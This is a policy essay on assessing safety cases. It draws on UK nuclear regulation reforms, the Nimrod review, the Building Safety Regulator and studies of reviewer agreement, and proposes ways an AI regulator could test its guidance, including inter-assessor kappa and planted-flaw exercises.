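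One example comes from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design had its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing as relevant good practice a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which is a different type of reactor. One alternative they raised was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and expense. The inspectors had taken a sound practice from one plant without thinking enough about whether it was relevant to another.

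Companies also add measures that no inspector has asked for. One dutyholder told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like the change. The regulator said that nobody had asked it about the change. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

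ONR's inspection guide is about delivering "right first time" safety cases, and that phrase may have encouraged some of this caution. The taskforce lists the desire for "right first time" success among the causes of measures that far exceed ALARP. The phrase discourages careless submissions, but a nervous company could take it as a reason to add every analysis it can think of.

Shared guidance has not made regulators consistent either. The taskforce says that individual inspectors, or the contractors who assess for them, may focus on minor details, and that different parts of one regulator can disagree. At Winfrith, a site in Dorset, contractors had been removing asbestos for four years when a change in regulators led to the withdrawal of their approved plan. The site operator had to get a second asbestos licence, although the work did not change. The delay lasted a year and cost about £8.5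 million.

These accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The taskforce does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, because it wanted people to speak openly. Its chapters on simplification and risk contain no figures for how much longer safety cases have become. In most of the examples caution achieved little, so they cannot show how often a persistent inspector found a real fault. The modular manufacturing story is more convincing than most because the regulator's account matches the company's.

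Some critics also dispute the taskforce's facts. 39 Essex Chambers' *Going Nuclear* quotes a complaint that the taskforce's review contains errors in its environmental evidence, which doesn't concern safety cases, and notes that the campaigner Sam Dumitriu has defended the examples in detail. An earlier government review, *Office for Nuclear Regulation Post Implementation Review 2022* (2022), concluded that ONR was fulfilling its regulatory purposes effectively. Fingleton's taskforce also praises the sector's safety record, so the two reviews mostly differ over how much should be spent to achieve it.

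An AI regulator may not see the same kind of excess. The taskforce thinks nuclear companies overspend on safety partly because they have weak financial incentives to control costs. AI developers compete to release models quickly, so they have less reason to add expensive safeguards just to please an assessor. But they can produce text with little effort, so the more likely failure is a long safety case for a model with few safeguards.

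### The safety case reset

The taskforce recommended a "reset" in which dutyholders would write shorter safety cases for the people who run the plant. The government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations on 13 March 2026. According to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, senior executives from site operators have committed to simplifying their safety cases, and the new methods should be fully in place by mid-2027.

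In June 2026, ONR replaced two of its guides, TAG-050 on periodic reviews and TAG-051 on safety cases, with TAG-001. At about 44 pages, the new guide is longer than TAG-051 alone, which had 39, but it covers both subjects. Two changes in wording could affect inspectors' judgement more than the length does:

| Subject | ONR, old guide (TAG-051) | ONR, new guide (TAG-001) | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
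| What a case demonstrates | "high standards of nuclear safety" | Safety "to the standards required by the law" | An inspector who objects has to identify a legal shortfall. |
| Who else may rely on the guide | It indicates to dutyholders the standards ONR expects | No such sentence in the section on purpose | Dutyholders have less reason to treat the guide as a specification. |

The first change brings the guide closer to the legal duty. The second may achieve little, because when ONR announced the new guide it still described its technical guides as helping dutyholders to understand "what is expected of them". ONR cannot easily tell companies what it expects while also telling them not to treat this as a requirement.

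ONR says the reset will not compromise the strength of safety standards. The government goes further and promises to "strengthen safety by focusing on outcomes". ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that the reset will require a "mindset shift by regulators and industry", so he does not expect new wording to be enough. ONR does not explain in either of its announcements how it will check whether inspectors still find as many serious faults.

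39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) asks how far the wider reforms could weaken established principles of administrative law and regulatory independence. In a passage quoted in Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment*, the Prime Minister says he expects regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while maintaining the independence of individual decisions. ONR told a committee of the UK Parliament that this independence is a "red line". An inspector may still wonder how much support she would get if a justified refusal delayed a major project.

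Another of the taskforce's proposals could bias judgements towards leniency. The taskforce wants ONR to appoint someone from outside the team on each important project to challenge overly conservative decisions. The examples in the review suggest that this would be useful. But the appointee would not challenge decisions that were too lenient, and inspectors would learn that they need to defend only their cautious decisions. An AI regulator that creates such a post should have its holder challenge acceptances as well as refusals.

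The new guide does not itself lower the standard of evidence. ONR kept its expectation of verifiable evidence, its list of symptoms of poor cases, and its appendix on the Nimrod, which describes in detail what happens when nobody challenges a safety case properly.

### When everyone assumed the aircraft was safe

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes the best-documented example of assessment that failed to detect a dangerous safety case. The Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write the case. In the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave calls the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

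Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Some companies wrote them only to comply with a requirement, and the repetitive format made the writing secretarial work. In a few instances, secretaries at consultancies had prepared them. Writers made the documents long to justify invoices and to create a "thud factor". These cases tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted.

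The reviewers of the Nimrod safety case did not correct its faults. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry accepted BAE Systems' work with little review, and notes Haddon-Cave's regret that neither the ministry nor its adviser QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions". The auditors' habit of examining process instead of substance did not help, because a contractor can truthfully say it held the required meetings even when its safety case misses the main hazard.

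Operators at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had the most practical knowledge but could not help because they did not know the original safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a safety case that the engineers who run the agents every day have never seen. An assessor could test for this in an afternoon by asking three of those engineers what the case assumes about their work.

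Regulators responded partly by adding the lessons to their guidance. *MASSC*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air system safety cases, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. The ministry's procurement organisation also examined its use of independent safety auditors, as its guidance on them explains (DE&S, 2011). These steps are sensible, but assessors can treat a warning against tick-box assessment as one more item to check off.

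Fingleton and Haddon-Cave both object to long documents and routine outsourcing, but Fingleton's taskforce would have some reviewers concentrate on process. Under its plan for defence, the organisation closest to the work would do most of the technical review. A second group would check processes and examine selected high-risk areas, and an independent third group would check that management and governance arrangements work. The taskforce reasonably wants to stop the three groups from repeating the same analysis. However, if the first group believes the system is "safe anyway", the independent group might never see the evidence that it isn't. Every independent audit should examine at least one narrow part of the technical evidence in depth.

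### What studies of other assessors show

Accident statistics cannot establish whether safety cases work, so Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest asking whether safety case regimes are better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. Studies of other professions can at least show how much assessors disagree and how many faults they miss.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial with food safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. Half the staff spent over four months visiting premises in pairs, scoring violations separately and then discussing their differences. Although they saw identical conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time. The department used the disagreements to decide where inspectors needed training and clearer guidance. In their ordinary solo inspections, the paired inspectors then recorded 17–19% more violations than the others,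 and their scores seemed to vary less.

A kitchen is much easier to judge than a safety argument, so the figure of 60% does not transfer to AI. But a regulator can still use the method, by having two assessors rate the same claims separately and rewriting the guidance wherever they disagree for no good reason.

Journal reviewing is closer to judging a safety case. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise, so assessors who share a guide should be able to agree more.

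Agreement between assessors matters less than whether they find the faults. Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the *BMJ* papers with nine major errors inserted in each (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*). The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training had only a small effect. Assessors of a safety case should find more, because they have weeks instead of hours and can question the developer, but a regulator won't know how many more unless it tests them.

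Evidence on checklists is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found a statistically insignificant fall from 0.71% to 0.65% across 101 hospitals. Both studies compared periods before and after hospitals introduced checklists, so other improvements could have influenced the results. A checklist may help more when staff change how they work than when they only complete the form.

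Surgical checklists mostly remind people to do things they already know how to do. A checklist could likewise remind an AI assessor to compare the tested version of a model with the released one, but she would have to judge for herself whether a simulated attack resembles a real one.

Fixed rules can also beat unaided judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that statistical rules were on average about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions. But people usually derive such rules from many past cases with known outcomes. Frontier AI has hardly any such cases, so an AI regulator should not replace its assessors' judgement with a scoring formula.

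### A regulator that had to start quickly

Britain's Building Safety Regulator shows that approvals can run late when a new body starts making decisions before applicants know what it requires. Parliament created the regulator through the Building Safety Act 2022, after the Grenfell Tower fire. Since October 2023, developers of new high-rise housing in England have needed its approval before they start building. It was supposed to decide within 12 weeks, but many decisions took far longer.

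The regulator blamed poor applications for much of the delay, while developers complained that they did not know how to show compliance. Both could be right, since an applicant who doesn't know what the assessor expects is likely to send too little or far too much. In December 2025, a House of Lords committee called for clearer guidance on what applicants should provide.

Building regulators could draw on long-established building standards, but an AI regulator would have less to refer to. It should therefore publish worked examples of an acceptable case and a rejected one before its first deadline, then publish the common reasons for rejection every few months. Otherwise, developers will learn its expectations from rumours and consultants.

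### Measuring agreement on a draft

A regulator can test its guidance before publishing it. In a hypothetical example, two assessors use a draft guide to rate the same 40 claims without discussing them. Each finds 28 adequate, and they give the same rating to 30 of the 40.

| | Second assessor: adequate | Second assessor: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: adequate** | 23 | 5 | 28 |
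| **First assessor: inadequate** | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| **Total** | 28 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 75% of the claims, which sounds good, but they would often agree by luck. If each assessor called 70% of claims adequate at random, both would say "adequate" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "inadequate" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance alone would therefore produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa removes this from the observed agreement, *pₒ*, and from the maximum possible:

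*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40

The assessors thus achieved about 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. With 40 claims, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the regulator could not tell whether a second draft with a kappa of 0.5 was better. It would need about 400 claims to estimate kappa to within 0.1.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all claims get the same rating. Suppose each assessor finds 36 of the 40 claims adequate and they agree on 34 (85%). Agreement is high, but kappa falls to 0.17 because they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. The regulator should therefore publish the whole table alongside the kappa.

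The most useful result is the list of ten claims the assessors disagreed on. The regulator should ask both assessors to explain their ratings. If one thought "independent testing" meant testing by another team and the other thought it meant testing by another company, the drafters need to define the term. If both understood the guide but weighed the evidence differently, new wording may not help.

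### Measuring accuracy with planted flaws

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong. To measure accuracy, the regulator needs claims that it already knows to be sound or flawed. It can write a realistic safety case and plant flaws in it, such as crashed test runs scored as failures or a conclusion broader than its evidence. Specialists who do not take part in the test should confirm that each flaw is serious and that the other claims are sound.

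Suppose 16 of the 40 claims contain a planted flaw and the other 24 are sound. After seeing the kappa of 0.40, the drafters add a detailed checklist and repeat the test with two similar assessors and an equivalent set of claims.

| Invented result | First draft | Draft with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the assessors agreed | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Flawed claims that each assessor rejected | 8 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
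| Flawed claims that at least one assessor rejected | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Sound claims that each assessor rejected | 4 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

With the checklist, agreement between the two assessors (measured by kappa) doubled and they rejected fewer sound claims, but they missed more flaws. Both caught the same five flaws, whereas with the first draft they noticed different problems and caught 11 between them. A regulator that measured only agreement would have published the checklist, even though it was the worse draft.

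The drafters should test the guide on safety cases with planted flaws, some that match items in the guide and some that do not. One group of assessors should use the guide and another should work without it, so that the regulator can tell whether it helps. If the group with the guide finds more of the listed flaws but fewer of the unlisted ones, the guide is narrowing assessors' attention. The test should also include sound claims in an unusual format, because an assessor who rejects these is probably checking the layout.

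Two assessors per draft are too few to compare the drafts reliably. To distinguish a detection rate of 50% from 70% with 80% power, the regulator needs about 93 attempts for each draft. Six assessors looking for 16 flaws each would make 96 attempts, but these are not fully independent, since most assessors will miss a well-hidden flaw. Ten or twelve assessors per draft would be safer. A small regulator could borrow some from testing institutes, universities and other regulators, provided it reports their results separately from those of its own staff.

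### Testing caution, pressure and side effects

Overcautious assessors may reject sound claims, or they may accept a claim only after demanding expensive evidence that could not change their decision. In the test, assessors should list everything they would ask the developer for and, for each item, say what result would change their rating. If they cannot name one, the request is probably unnecessary. The regulator can then compare the number of unnecessary requests between drafts of the guidance, which would be better evidence of gold-plating than anecdotes.

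The regulator should also test whether assessors stand by a correct refusal. After each rating, someone playing the developer could complain about delay and offer a confident but irrelevant answer. If an assessor gives way, the interviewer should ask what in the guide she could have relied on. She may have needed a clearer principle or, more likely, her manager's support.

The regulator should also test how presentations affect assessors' judgement. Haddon-Cave recommended discouraging PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch rather than think. Half of the assessors could see the developer's presentation before reading the case and the other half afterwards. If the first group finds fewer planted flaws, the regulator should move the presentation later in the review.

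Developers will write their safety cases to fit the guide, so the drafters should ask a few developers to prepare a short case from it. The drafters can then count how many pages repeat the guide's headings and phrases, and ask the developers what they added only because they thought an assessor would expect it. The developers might also reveal how they would satisfy a principle on paper without making the model safer, which would be the most valuable result.

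Testing has to continue after publication, since people behave differently when real products and deadlines are involved. A second assessor could rate one case in ten without knowing the first rating. When a serious incident occurs, the regulator should check whether the assessors had seen the relevant evidence and, if so, why they accepted it. It should also repeat the planted-flaw test each year with new flaws, because assessors will remember the old ones and developers will eventually hear about them.
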